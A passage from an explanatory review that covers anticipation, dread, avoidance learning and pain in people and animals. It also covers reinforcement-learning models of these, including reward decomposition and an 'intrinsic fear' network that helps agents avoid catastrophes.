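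If the agent believed each new plan, it would do better by its own measure than if it kept to the original one. It would always be looking forward to a meal six steps away, which gives a pleasure of about 1.6 at every step and a discounted total of 15.9, compared with 14.9 for the original plan. Loewenstein doubts that people can fool themselves for so long. Someone who has put off the same treat several times may stop believing that he will ever have it, and then he has nothing to look forward to and no reason to wait.

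An agent could solve this problem by committing itself to eat at step 6, which would give it the full 14.9. People often do this with bookings or arrangements with friends. The commitment doesn't have to be absolute. Suppose a restaurant has a table at step 6 and no other until step 24. At step 6, waiting for the later table is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁸ × 6.4 = 9.6, so the agent eats, even if it makes a new plan then. Being sure that it would otherwise not eat until step 24 could also give the agent a reason to eat at step 6.

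In *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, Cosaert and Potoms (2024) propose an internal form of commitment. As a planned purchase gets closer, less time remains for looking forward to it, so a person is tempted to cut it back. In their model, people give more weight to anticipation as the end of the planning period approaches, which keeps the plan stable.

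They tested the model on a year of quarterly spending by Spanish households. The version with anticipation and enjoyment but no pleasure from memories was consistent with the behaviour of about two thirds of them, without assuming that they broke their plans. Spending in these households shifted towards the end of the year most strongly for restaurants, cinema, recreation and long-distance travel, which are plausible things to look forward to. But some households may have bought these things late because they could not afford them earlier, and the data do not show who was short of cash.

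### Paying to get pain over with

Dread is easier to study in a laboratory than looking forward because a shock hurts immediately. Loewenstein cites a 1959 experiment in which rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one. In 2006, Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned people's brains while they waited for shocks, and found that some participants would take a stronger shock to avoid a longer wait. A model in which every moment of waiting is equally unpleasant fitted the participants' choices better than discounting alone. It also fitted activity in several brain regions, including areas that process touch.

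Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, asked how dread depends on the length of the wait. In their experiment, 35 people chose between a sooner and a later burst of moderately painful shocks to the back of the hand, up to about 15 minutes ahead, and then received the bursts they had chosen. The later burst had more shocks in half of the choices and fewer in the other half, so anyone who cared only about the number of shocks would choose the later one half the time.

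Two people did not mind the shocks. The other 33 chose the later burst only 29% of the time, and they accepted the larger number of shocks in about a third of their choices. Eight of them always chose the sooner burst, whatever its size. Of the remaining 25, 12 preferred the pain sooner, 7 paid no attention to timing and 4 preferred it later. The last 2 wanted to avoid a medium delay but didn't mind a long one.

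In a second experiment, 30 people chose between imaginary dental appointments that ranged from the same day to almost eight months away. Each appointment would last 15 minutes and cause a stated level of pain, and its date would not affect their teeth. They chose the later appointment 38% of the time. Half clearly preferred the earlier date, and only three people clearly preferred the later one.

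Story and colleagues compared several accounts of dread. Dread might stay constant, or it might grow as the pain gets closer. If it grows, people might add up all the future dread at full strength, or they might discount dread that is further off. The table compares these three accounts for a shock that is as bad as the meal is good (−10) and lies some steps ahead. It uses the same discount factor of 0.9, with dread set so that all three accounts agree when the delay is one step.

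| Delay in steps | Constant dread | Growing dread, not discounted | Growing dread, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | −11.7 | −11.7 | −11.7 |
| 6 | −21.5 | −18.0 | −14.9 |
| 20 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −8.5 |
| 60 | −162 | −27.0 | −0.3 |

If dread is constant, even a trivial pain becomes unbearable when it is far enough away. If dread grows as the shock approaches and people don't discount it, a longer delay always makes the shock worse, but by less and less. If they do discount it, a medium delay is worst, and a delay of 18 steps or more is better than having the shock now.

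A model in which dread grows but is not itself discounted best fit the group data in both experiments. In this model, dread is proportional to the discounted value of the coming pain, so the brain could use a single signal as both a forecast and a source of displeasure. Heart rate and sweating also rise more and more steeply as people wait for a shock. But only two people behaved as discounted dread implies. More people might do so over delays longer than 15 minutes, although the students in Loewenstein's survey put a higher value on avoiding a shock ten years away than one a year away.

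Choosing sooner pain does not prove that the wait would have felt unpleasant, and *Social discounting of pain* deliberately uses "dread" only as a label for that choice. The choice also depends on how the pain is described. In half of Story and colleagues' trials, the screen presented the shocks as a reduction from a maximum instead of an increase from a baseline. Participants chose the sooner burst in 67% of these trials, compared with 74% of the others, so thinking of the outcome as relief weakened dread without removing it.

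David Hardisty and Elke Weber found in 2020 that dread outweighs looking forward, because waiting for something good also makes people impatient, whereas waiting for something bad is mostly unpleasant. An agent that used the same η for good and bad outcomes would be as willing to postpone a treat as to hurry a shock of the same size, whereas people seem keener to hurry the shock.

### News that improves the wait

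People often want to know how something will turn out even if they can't do anything about it. Looking forward does not explain this by itself. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of a prize. If she finds out at once, half the time she can look forward to it fully and half the time not at all. If she doesn't find out, she can look forward to it half as much every time, which comes to the same amount on average.

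Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, suggest that surprising news makes the feeling stronger. If the prize is worth R and comes after a delay T, the value of a cue that announces it is

Q = ηA + B

B is the discounted prize, R × e^(−rT). A is the total discounted pleasure of looking forward to it, before any boost from surprise:

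A = R × (e^(−rT) − e^(−νT)) / (ν − r)

This is nearly the same as Loewenstein's model for an instantaneous event. The new part is that η depends on δ, the prediction error when the cue appears:

η = η₀ + c|δ|

The constant η₀ is the ordinary strength of anticipation, and c determines how much a surprise adds. The prediction error lasts only a moment, but its effect on η continues for the whole wait.

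The idea came from experiments in which pigeons chose options that gave them less food. In a 1990 experiment by Spetch and colleagues, pigeons could choose one key that always led to food or another that led to food half the time. After they chose the uncertain key, a signal immediately showed whether food was coming. When the food came soon after the signal, the pigeons tended to choose the certain key, but with longer delays they moved towards the uncertain one. In other experiments, pigeons preferred a 50% chance of food with a signal to a 75% chance without one, and a 20% chance to a 50% chance.

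In the model, the certain key brings no surprise, so it is worth η₀A + B. After the uncertain key, the pigeon expects half of Q, since no food is worth nothing to it. The good signal therefore gives an error of Q/2. Putting this into the equations gives

Q = (η₀A + B) / (1 − cA/2)

The uncertain key is worth half of this, which is more than the certain key is worth whenever cA is greater than 1. The values below use Iigaya and colleagues' illustrative numbers, with delays given as multiples of 1/r and the food worth 1.

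| Delay | Certain food | 50% chance with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 1.4 | 1.75 | 3.49 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

When the delay is short, there is little time to look forward to the food, and when it is very long, discounting removes most of the pleasure of looking forward. At delays in between, a surprise can be worth more than the food given up for it. Nobody has clearly observed animals going back to guaranteed food at very long delays, though one of the four pigeons in the 1990 experiment may have done so.

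The formula also contains a feedback loop, because a larger error makes the signal more valuable, which in turn makes the error larger. If cA reaches 2, the signal has no stable value, much like the runaway bonus for expecting a meal. Iigaya and colleagues show that the results hardly change if the boost levels off for large errors.

The pigeons pecked eagerly after a signal that food was coming when they had been uncertain of getting it, but stayed fairly quiet when they had chosen certain food. Iigaya and colleagues treat the eager pecking as a sign of stronger anticipation. But pecking at a signal resembles the rats' nibbling at a lever, so it may show craving. A surprising signal could attract the bird more strongly without making the wait more pleasant.

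### Waiting for a picture

Human experiments are less open to this doubt, since people can say how they feel. Iigaya and colleagues used pictures of female models as rewards for heterosexual men, because the men could enjoy a picture at once, unlike money. Fourteen men repeatedly chose whether to find out immediately if a picture was coming or only at the end of the wait. The chance of a picture was 50% either way. They had no clear preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but chose to find out immediately when it was 20 or 40 seconds. A second experiment with 31 men mixed the delays at random and had the same result.

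In the fitted model, getting no picture was, surprisingly, about as bad for the men as getting one was good, with values of −0.84 and 0.85. They dreaded a blank screen, and early bad news made that dread stronger. The boost depends on the size of the error and not its sign because a negative boost could turn dread into pleasure after bad news. In the model, the men had no preference at short delays because dread and looking forward balanced each other. Their dread was concentrated in the last few seconds, so a longer wait mainly gave them more time to look forward. This does not contradict Hardisty and Weber, since missing a picture is a mild disappointment compared with an electric shock.

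Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *The value of what's to come*, repeated the task with 39 men in a brain scanner. They varied the probability of a picture from 5% to 95% and the delay from 1 to 40 seconds. The men's preference for early news was again stronger when the wait was longer, but the effect of probability differed from person to person.

During the wait, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracks how much people value things, followed the model's signal for looking forward to the reward. As the reward approaches, an ordinary forecast of it rises in much the same way, so earlier studies could easily have confused the two signals. Iigaya and colleagues analyzed both together and found that the region followed looking forward much more closely. This is some of the best evidence that the brain does more during a pleasant wait than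 forecast the reward.

Activity in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons matched the prediction error when the news came, and the match was closer when the error included the pleasure of looking forward as well as the picture. The hippocampus, which helps with memory and imagining the future, responded to surprising news and stayed more active throughout the wait. Men whose choices implied a larger boost also had a stronger link between the hippocampus and the prefrontal region, but the correlation was only 0.37. The scans can't show that any of these regions causes the preference. The men's informal reports mostly fitted the idea that good news made the wait more exciting, but nobody measured their feelings second by second.

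### Is the news valuable in itself?

A rival explanation is that animals value information for its own sake. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between targets before a large or small drink of water. One target always led to a signal that showed the size of the drink, another did so half the time, and the third never did. None of the targets changed the size of the drink, but the monkeys preferred those that led to the signal more often.

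The researchers also recorded from the lateral habenula, a small brain region whose neurons fire less when things turn out better than expected. These neurons responded differently to the same signal depending on how likely the monkey had been to receive any information. The researchers concluded that the neurons respond to errors in predicting information as well as reward.

Iigaya and colleagues can account for this without giving information a value. If a signal that predicts a large drink also starts a pleasant wait, the signal is worth more than the drink alone. A monkey that isn't sure of getting the signal will therefore have a larger ordinary prediction error when it appears.

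Iigaya and colleagues' main argument against a fixed value for information is that preferences for early news depend on the delay before the reward. News that settles a 50% chance contains the same amount of information whether the reward comes in 2 seconds or 40. Animals' preferences also don't follow the amount of information as the odds change. And people tend to avoid early news when the outcome is unpleasant, which Iigaya and colleagues also take as evidence against the idea that people simply dislike uncertainty.

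These arguments count against giving each piece of information a fixed value, but information could still have some value of its own. The boost is also an extra assumption, and without it the model can't explain the preference, because early news would make no difference on average. Someone who thinks that uncertainty is unpleasant could equally assume that it gets worse with every second of waiting. For pleasant outcomes, this would also make early news more valuable when the wait is longer.

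Very long waits could help decide between the two explanations. If people want early news because uncertainty is unpleasant from the start, they should still want it when the reward is far away. If they want it so they can look forward to the reward, the preference should disappear, because most of that pleasure comes near the end of the wait and people discount it for being so far off. Iigaya and colleagues calculated that a test with 30 people would need waits of more than 135 seconds to detect the change, over three times the longest wait in their experiments.

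## How fear takes over from pain in learning to avoid harm

The volunteers in Story and colleagues' experiment could bring a shock forward to shorten the dread, but they couldn't prevent it. When animals can prevent a shock, their behaviour is harder to explain. Suppose a rat hears a buzzer and gets a shock ten seconds later unless it first jumps over a barrier. After some training it jumps every time and gets no more shocks. Animals often carry on like this for a very long time, even though, as *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* (2006) points out, they seem to receive nothing for it once the shocks have ended and so should soon stop.

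A theory has to explain why the absence of a shock matters after a jump, given that the rat isn't getting a shock when it eats or sleeps either. Calling the absence a reward doesn't help much, because aversive events are absent nearly all the time, as Lloyd and Dayan (2016) note in *Safety out of control*.

### Escaping from the buzzer

The psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed *two-factor theory* as a solution, which *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews along with its rivals. The first factor is Pavlovian learning, in which the rat comes to fear the buzzer because it precedes the shock. The second is learning from consequences. Jumping takes the rat away from the buzzer or turns it off, and the resulting drop in fear reinforces the jump. In Mowrer's view, the rat jumps to escape the buzzer, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

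The theory also influenced therapy. Therapists who expose patients to a feared situation often keep them there until the fear subsides, because leaving while still afraid might reinforce leaving. But patients improve about as much if they leave while their fear is high.

Experiments with dogs raised another problem for the idea that a drop in fear reinforces avoidance. In 1953, Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer to avoid a shock, then turned off the shocks for good and kept sounding the buzzer. This normally makes fear fade, but the dogs went on jumping for a long time. A drop in fear could not have reinforced the jumps if the dogs were no longer afraid, and if they were still afraid, it is unclear why hearing the buzzer so many times without a shock had not ended their fear.

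The strength of an animal's avoidance doesn't match its visible fear. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, answers that fear is an internal expectation, which need not show in behaviour. This defence of the theory is reasonable, but it needs an account of how the expectation changes from trial to trial.

### A worked example

*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes an actor-critic model that Moutoussis, Dayan and others published in 2008. The critic learns how bad each moment of the warning is, which corresponds to Mowrer's first factor. The actor learns to jump, which corresponds to the second.

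A small version of the model needs only two states for the buzzer: its start and the late part just before the shock is due. The shock is a reward of −10, and the safe side of the barrier has a value of 0. As with Pavlov's dog, γ is 1 and the critic corrects a value by half the error. At first the barrier is too high to jump, and the values of both parts of the buzzer gradually fall to −10. Then the experimenter lowers the barrier. When the rat first jumps, the error is 0 + 0 − (−10) = 10, although the rat has received no reward.

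| Stage | Value at the start of the buzzer | Value late in the buzzer | Error if the rat now jumps at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After many shocks with no escape | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| After one jump | −5 | −10 | 5 |
| After two jumps | −2.5 | −10 | 2.5 |
| After many jumps | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The positive errors make the actor more likely to jump. They also raise the critic's estimate for the start of the buzzer, so the rat becomes less afraid as it gets better at jumping. Eventually the error reaches 0. The jump then gets no further reinforcement, but the actor's probabilities also stay the same, so the rat keeps jumping. A drop in fear is needed only while the rat is learning the response, which removes the difficulty with Solomon's dogs.

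If the trained rat hesitates, it enters the late part of the buzzer, and the error is 0 + (−10) − 0 = −10. This discourages hesitation even if no shock follows. It also lowers the value at the start to −5, so the next time the rat jumps promptly, the error is 5, which strengthens jumping again.

The only reward in this model is the shock. Fear is a value estimate, and Mowrer's relief is the change in that estimate when the rat jumps. If relief were itself a reward, the rat could learn to jump back and forth across the barrier, like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. As a change in the value estimate, relief doesn't encourage this, because the estimate falls when the rat returns to the buzzer by as much as it rose when the rat left.

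A forward model could also explain the jumping. Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that an animal expects a shock if it stays and none if it jumps, and prefers none. An animal that always jumps never finds out that staying has become safe. Lloyd and Dayan describe evidence that rats use such forecasts. When researchers gave rats shocks together with morphine, the rats later worked less to avoid shocks, much as rats work less for sugar water after learning to dislike it. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* (2018) reports that people use both planning and stored values to avoid pain, and that they switch between the two more readily than when they learn from rewards.

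### How avoidance ends

In the last row of the table, the late part of the buzzer still has a value of −10 because the rat never stays to experience it. If the experimenter blocks the jump, the value at the start falls from 0 to −5 on the first trial, even without a shock, so fear should come back. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Peter Lovibond and colleagues in which this happened in people who had learned to cancel a shock by clicking a button.

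Blocking the response can also cure the fear. Suppose the effort of jumping has a value of −1. Staying becomes the better choice once the value of the late part of the buzzer rises above −1. Each full trial without a shock halves that value, from −10 to −5, −2.5, −1.25 and about −0.6, so four blocked trials are enough. Therapists use the same method, called exposure with response prevention, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients enter a situation they fear and hold back whatever they usually do to stay safe. In Moutoussis and colleagues' simulation, the treatment only has to weaken the fear enough for the agent to stay sometimes, because it can then unlearn the remaining fear without further blocking.

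Without this help, avoidance fades very slowly. In one experiment, rodents first received unavoidable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The researchers then turned off the shocks and, at the same time, gave the animals a way to jump to safety. The animals jumped faster and faster over the first 20 trials, even though the shocks had stopped. It took about 270 trials before they stayed past the time when the shock used to come. In the model, this change results from occasional late jumps. With each one, the animal learns that a slightly later moment is harmless, so it gradually jumps later and finally stops jumping.

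Many people's anxieties don't fade like this, and some grow without any disaster. Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance alone can't be the cause, and use Bayes' rule to show why. Suppose a woman with social anxiety thinks there is a 20% chance that coffee shops are safe for her. If they are dangerous, she expects people to mock her on half of her visits. After one visit without mockery, the chance that they are safe should be

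0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

If she stays at home, she learns nothing and the chance remains at 20%. Avoidance can preserve her fear but not increase it.

Moutoussis and colleagues hypothesize that some people treat a harmless experience as a near miss, and they propose tests of this idea. The woman gets anxious in the coffee shop and concludes that something terrible almost happened. Her fear then counts as an outcome as well as a forecast. A rat that sits through the buzzer without a shock normally has an error of 0 − (−10) = 10, which reduces its fear. If it counted the fear itself as a harm of 10, the error would be −10 − (−10) = 0, and it would learn nothing from being unharmed. The agent that took its own expectation of a meal as reward made much the same mistake.

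### Safety as a gain

Lloyd and Dayan see the end of danger as a good outcome in itself, so the rat jumps towards safety as well as away from the buzzer. Several findings that Krypotos and colleagues review point this way:

- Animals learn faster if their response takes them to a safe place.
- They can learn to avoid a shock even when their response does not turn off the warning, which contradicts Mowrer's original theory.
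- Rats prefer a compartment where a light comes before each unavoidable shock to one where shocks come without warning, perhaps because they can relax whenever the light is off.

A single value estimate can account for much of this. In a box where shocks are common, a tone that signals "no shock" moves the rat from a bad state to a neutral one. If the box is worth −10 and the tone 0, the tone produces a prediction error of +10, which can reinforce whatever action turned it on even though the tone itself has no positive value.

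Dopamine measurements provide a more direct test. In the worked example, the start of the buzzer ends up with a value of 0, so the buzzer should cause no error in a well-trained rat. If safety were a gain of 10, the buzzer would come to predict that gain and cause a positive error. Lloyd and Dayan describe how Oleson and colleagues measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine fell at the warning when rats could not escape the shock. When they could, it rose on trials where they went on to avoid the shock and fell on trials where they failed.

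*On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (2013) therefore proposes that the meaning of the warning changes. At first it frightens the rat and makes it freeze, which interferes with jumping. Later it becomes the earliest sign of safety and encourages the rat to jump. This proposal fits the measurements better than the worked example does. But a rat that was afraid of the whole box might be slightly relieved to hear a buzzer it knew how to deal with, and that relief would also raise dopamine.

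If safety were simply an extra reward, animals would have a reason to seek danger so they could escape it. Lloyd and Dayan avoid this by adding an opposing signal that penalizes being in danger. If the penalty for entering danger equals the reward for leaving it, the two cancel, and the total is the same as with a single value estimate. The brain might therefore use two signals to compute one quantity. Dopamine could carry the positive signal and serotonin the negative one, though Lloyd and Dayan concede that recordings from serotonin neurons have not supported this idea.

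Rats given drugs that block D2 dopamine receptors can still learn that a cue predicts a shock, but they are worse at learning to avoid the shock. This looks as if the critic still learns but the actor is impaired. However, the drugs may also make rats freeze more, which would stop them from jumping even if they had learned to.

### Fear that acts without being useful

Fear also influences behaviour through innate reactions. In the 1970s, Robert Bolles argued that a wild animal can't learn to avoid predators by trial and error, because its first mistake may kill it. Instead, frightened animals run, freeze or fight. Rats quickly learn to avoid a shock by running in a wheel, but much more slowly by rearing up in it.

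Krypotos and colleagues looked for such a reaction in people. They showed volunteers two shapes and gave a shock after one of them. They then removed the electrodes and asked the volunteers to move towards or away from the shapes in a computer task. People were faster when they had to avoid the shape that had come before the shock and approach the other one than when they had to do the reverse, even though there was no longer any shock to prevent.

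Innate reactions can override reward. Lloyd and Dayan mention squirrel monkeys that pulled at their leashes when they got a shock, even though pulling made the next shock come sooner. An agent that chose actions only by their estimated value would have learned to keep still. Fear or pain can therefore drive actions directly as well as predict outcomes, and this drive does not have to be a reward.

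The push to withdraw may still be useful while an animal is learning. Ordinary value estimates add good and bad outcomes together, so a large meal can hide a serious risk. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) models fear as a separate system that learns only from punishment and biases the agent towards withdrawal. In one version, this system's weight depends on the size of recent prediction errors, a rough measure of the agent's uncertainty. Engineers have built similar systems into artificial agents.

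### What pain does that fear cannot

Fear can prevent a burn only if the boy has already learned that the hotplate is dangerous. He could learn this from his parents, but somebody has to discover a new danger first, usually through pain. Fear is also corrected when the expected pain doesn't come. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (2022) gives the example of a patient who learns not to bend her knee after surgery. Some weeks later, she bends it without pain and learns that the movement is safe again.

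Pain also responds to harm that has already begun. If the boy touches the hotplate, a reflex pulls his hand away before he has decided anything, and the pain interrupts whatever he was doing. Fear can produce different behaviour. A rat that gets a shock through its feet leaps about, but when it returns to the place where it was shocked, it freezes.

According to *Pain* (2023), an evolutionary account, the brain turns pain up or down according to need, because unrestrained pain would disable an animal under attack. Pain is therefore not simply a measure of damage. The neuroscientist Ben Seymour treats it as a signal for learning and control. In his model, as Campero (2024) summarizes it in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, pain is the internal signal that reinforces learning at the cognitive level. In most reinforcement learning problems the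 environment supplies the reward, but on Seymour's account the brain produces the signal itself and can set it at the level that best protects the body.

A broken ankle hurts for weeks, although the damage happened in a second. Seymour and colleagues proposed that the brain can't directly observe how far an injury has healed, so it must infer this from the senses and the state of the body. In their account, the brain uses this estimate to choose between activity and rest, and we feel the signals it generates in doing so as pain. *Homeostasis after injury* (2026) turns this proposal into a reinforcement learning model. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) likewise describes the pain system as choosing protective actions under uncertainty.

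A simple calculation shows why pain might outlast the damage. Suppose walking on a healed ankle is worth 2, and walking on an unhealed one costs 20. If p is the chance that the ankle has not healed, walking is worthwhile only if

2(1 − p) > 20p

so p must be below 1/11. A person who is 85% sure that the ankle has healed should still rest it. But rest reveals little about whether the ankle can bear weight, just as jumping tells the rat nothing about whether the shocks have stopped. Someone who never tests the ankle may go on protecting it after it has healed. *Costly pain avoidance and its impact* (2025) found that healthy volunteers kept avoiding a cue for abdominal pain even when this led to pain they could not predict. Their fear of the pain also stayed high.

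The pain of a healing ankle is partly a prediction of the harm that walking might do. Enjoyment is similar on Dayan's account, because it comes with eating but anticipates nourishment. But unlike fear, this pain is tied to a particular part of the body and to what the person is doing with it at that moment.

Knowing about danger is a poor replacement for feeling pain. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (2025) describes patients who feel too little pain, for example because of spinal cord damage. They don't rest or guard injured parts as other people do, and are prone to chronic wounds and ruined joints. These patients can know that an injury is dangerous, but they would have to remember to protect it all day.

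### When fear and pain come apart

People with *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition that usually follows damage to a brain region called the insula, feel pain but don't seem to mind it. They can say that a pinprick hurts, yet they may smile and not pull their hand away. In reinforcement learning terms, they get the information about the injury without the negative reward. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who also reacted too little to threatening gestures, so asymbolia doesn't neatly separate pain from fear. The philosopher Colin Klein has argued that people with asymbolia have lost a more general concern for their own bodies, which would explain why they neither mind pain nor fear injury.

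In a raised maze with one walled arm and two open ones, rats learn to stay in the walled arm, and run back to it if someone puts them in an open one. According to Krypotos and colleagues, sedatives such as diazepam weaken the tendency to stay in the walled arm but not the tendency to run back to it. This suggests that avoiding a threat and escaping from one depend on different systems. However, the open arms frighten rats without hurting them, so the test doesn't separate fear from pain.

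Damage to the amygdala separates fear more clearly from the reaction to an unpleasant outcome. In 1995, Antoine Bechara and colleagues studied a woman who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. They showed her coloured slides and sounded a loud horn after one of the colours. Her skin responded normally to the horn, so the outcome signal was intact. But she never developed the skin response to the warning colour that normally goes with fear, even though she could say which colour came before the horn. A patient with damage to the hippocampus showed the opposite pattern, reacting to the colour without being able to say what it predicted.

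The horn was unpleasant rather than painful, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about pain. The woman could also still feel some kinds of fear. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked her and two other people with similar damage to breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked.

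## Artificial agents built with separate signals

Few patients have lost fear and nothing else, so it is hard to learn from them what a separate fear signal adds. Engineers can instead build one agent with the signal and one without it, and give both the same task. They have also built agents with separate signals for good and bad outcomes, or for each bodily need. Those designs don't separate anticipation from outcome, but they have the same mathematical problem, which is that dividing a reward into parts often makes no difference.

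### When two signals are equivalent to one

Suppose an agent receives a number f for food and a number p for pain at each step, and its designer wants pain to count double. The designer could combine them into one reward, f + 2p. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is then

(f₁ + 2p₁) + γ(f₂ + 2p₂) + γ²(f₃ + 2p₃) + …

Regrouping the terms gives

(f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …) + 2(p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …)

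If a single reward adds food and pain but counts pain twice, its value is the value of the food plus twice the value of the pain. Suppose the next step brings a burn of −3 and the step after it brings a meal of 10, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The value of the single reward is 2 × (−3) + 0.9 × 10 = 3. The separate estimates are 9 for food and −3 for pain, and 9 + 2 × (−3) is also 3. If the events are random, the same holds for the average values.

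An agent that learns two estimates and adds them with fixed weights can therefore do nothing that an agent with one estimate couldn't do. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, attach the condition that the parts share a discount factor. Separate signals can change behaviour in the following cases:

- The signals differ in learning rate or discounting. Suppose a first visit to a kitchen brings a meal worth 10 and a burn of −10. If the agent corrects its food estimate by 0.2 of the error and its pain estimate by 0.8, it values the kitchen at 2 − 8 = −6 and stays away, whereas a single signal would give 0.
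- The agent combines the signals in a non-linear way. Suppose one plan brings 10 units of food and no water, another brings 10 of water and no food, and a third brings 4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, one of the first two plans always scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the third. An agent that judges each plan by its scarcer resource does.
- The weights change with the agent's condition. One valley offers 3 units of food and 1 of water, and another offers 1 of food and 3 of water. An agent that stored only the totals has a value of 4 for both. An agent with separate estimates can double the weight of water when it is thirsty and get 5 and 7.
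- Each estimate assumes a different policy. The regrouping works only if both sums describe the same future behaviour.

A difference in discounting still matters after both estimates are accurate, whereas a difference in learning rate stops mattering then, provided the agent keeps visiting the kitchen and the kitchen doesn't change. If food has a discount factor of 0.5 and pain 0.9, a meal of 10 and a burn of −10, both five steps ahead, have discounted values of about 0.3 and −5.9.

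### Several learners and one body

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied an agent made up of several learners. Each learner has its own reward and estimates how much of that reward each action will bring. A central arbitrator adds up the learners' estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

The result depends on how the learners update their estimates. In *Q-learning*, the new estimate for an action includes the value of the best next action, while in *Sarsa* it includes the value of the next action the agent actually takes. These actions can differ because the arbitrator may not pick the one that is best for a particular learner.

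Laroche and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that stands between two goals. Suppose the goals are food and water, each worth 10, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either one. The agent can also stay where it is, and γ is 0.9.

| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the water | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay, with Q-learning | 9 | 9 | 18 |
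| Stay, with Sarsa, if the agent goes to the food next | 9 | 0 | 9 |

With Q-learning, the food learner's estimate for staying assumes that the agent will eat next, and the water learner's estimate assumes that it will drink next. The agent can't do both, but the total includes both, so it stays. The same totals apply at the next step, so it never eats or drinks. This happens even when the two options aren't equally good. If the water were worth only 8, staying would still have a total of 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

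Sarsa corrects the mistake. While the agent stays, each learner multiplies its estimate for staying by 0.9 at every full update, and the total drops below 10 after six updates. The agent then goes to one of the goals, and the total for staying settles at 9, the value a single learner would have found. Russell and Zimdars showed that an agent reaches the best overall policy with Sarsa learners but not with Q-learning learners.

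Laroche and colleagues also proved that if every learner sees the full state and updates towards the arbitrator's preferred action, the updates add up to exactly those of a single Q-learning agent. Separate learners then make no difference to behaviour. They can still make learning easier, because a learner concerned only with food may be able to ignore most of the state and so have a much smaller problem to solve.

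In 2017, Van Seijen and colleagues used the flawed version on a simplified Ms. Pac-Man game, with fruit scattered around a small maze. It learned much faster than several agents with a single network and ended up with a better policy. But when Laroche and colleagues added noise to the game, the flawed version became very unstable, while learners that followed the arbitrator's choices scored about the same as before.

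### A network that predicts danger

A neural network can forget a danger it has learned to avoid, unlike a boy who has kept away from the hotplate for years and still knows that it burns. The network usually learns from a store of recent experience, and once the agent stops having accidents, newer experience replaces the old accidents in the store. Further training then overwrites what the network had learned about them, and the agent gradually starts making the same mistake again.

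To prevent this, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a second network to estimate the probability F(s) that a state s is within a few steps of a catastrophe. Whenever the agent has a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states before it into a store of dangerous states and the earlier ones into a store of safe states. The danger network trains on equal numbers from each store, and the dangerous states stay there for good. The main network then learns from the target

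r + γV(s′) − λF(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the best next action and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the fear. The forecast of harm has become a punishment in its own right.

Unlike in potential-based shaping, the penalty isn't offset when the agent leaves the danger zone, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues bound how much reward this can lose. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of its time in danger. The penalty then lowers that policy's average reward per step by at most λε. With the penalty included, the new best policy must earn at least as much as the original one, and removing the penalty can't lower its average reward. Its average reward per step on the original task is therefore at most λε below the best possible.

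With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. The guarantee is much weaker if fear is strong. Lipton and colleagues used a λ of 40 in one task, which with the same ε would allow a loss of up to 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. The guarantee is also weak if doing the task well means staying close to danger. They imagine a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, with disaster just beyond the perfect one. A good barber would be near disaster almost all the time, so ε would be close to 1 and the theorem would guarantee very little. A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the danger network shrinks as the network gets more examples.

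Lipton and colleagues compared the fearful agent with an otherwise identical deep Q-network, a standard design at the time. In a task called Adventure Seeker, the player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but dies if it steps over the edge at the top. The ordinary agent soon learned to stop before the edge. With more training, it began to move uphill wherever it stood, and fell. All the fearful agents stopped dying within 14 runs.

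In another task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. With a short warning period, some danger networks signaled danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. The fearful agents did better with a warning period of 20 moves. The more successful danger networks often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mild from severe danger.

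The fearful agent scored more points than the ordinary agent in all three Atari games, but the results on safety were mixed. It died less often in Asteroids and about as often in Seaquest. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent scored nothing in a few thousand games, while the fearful one learned to cross.

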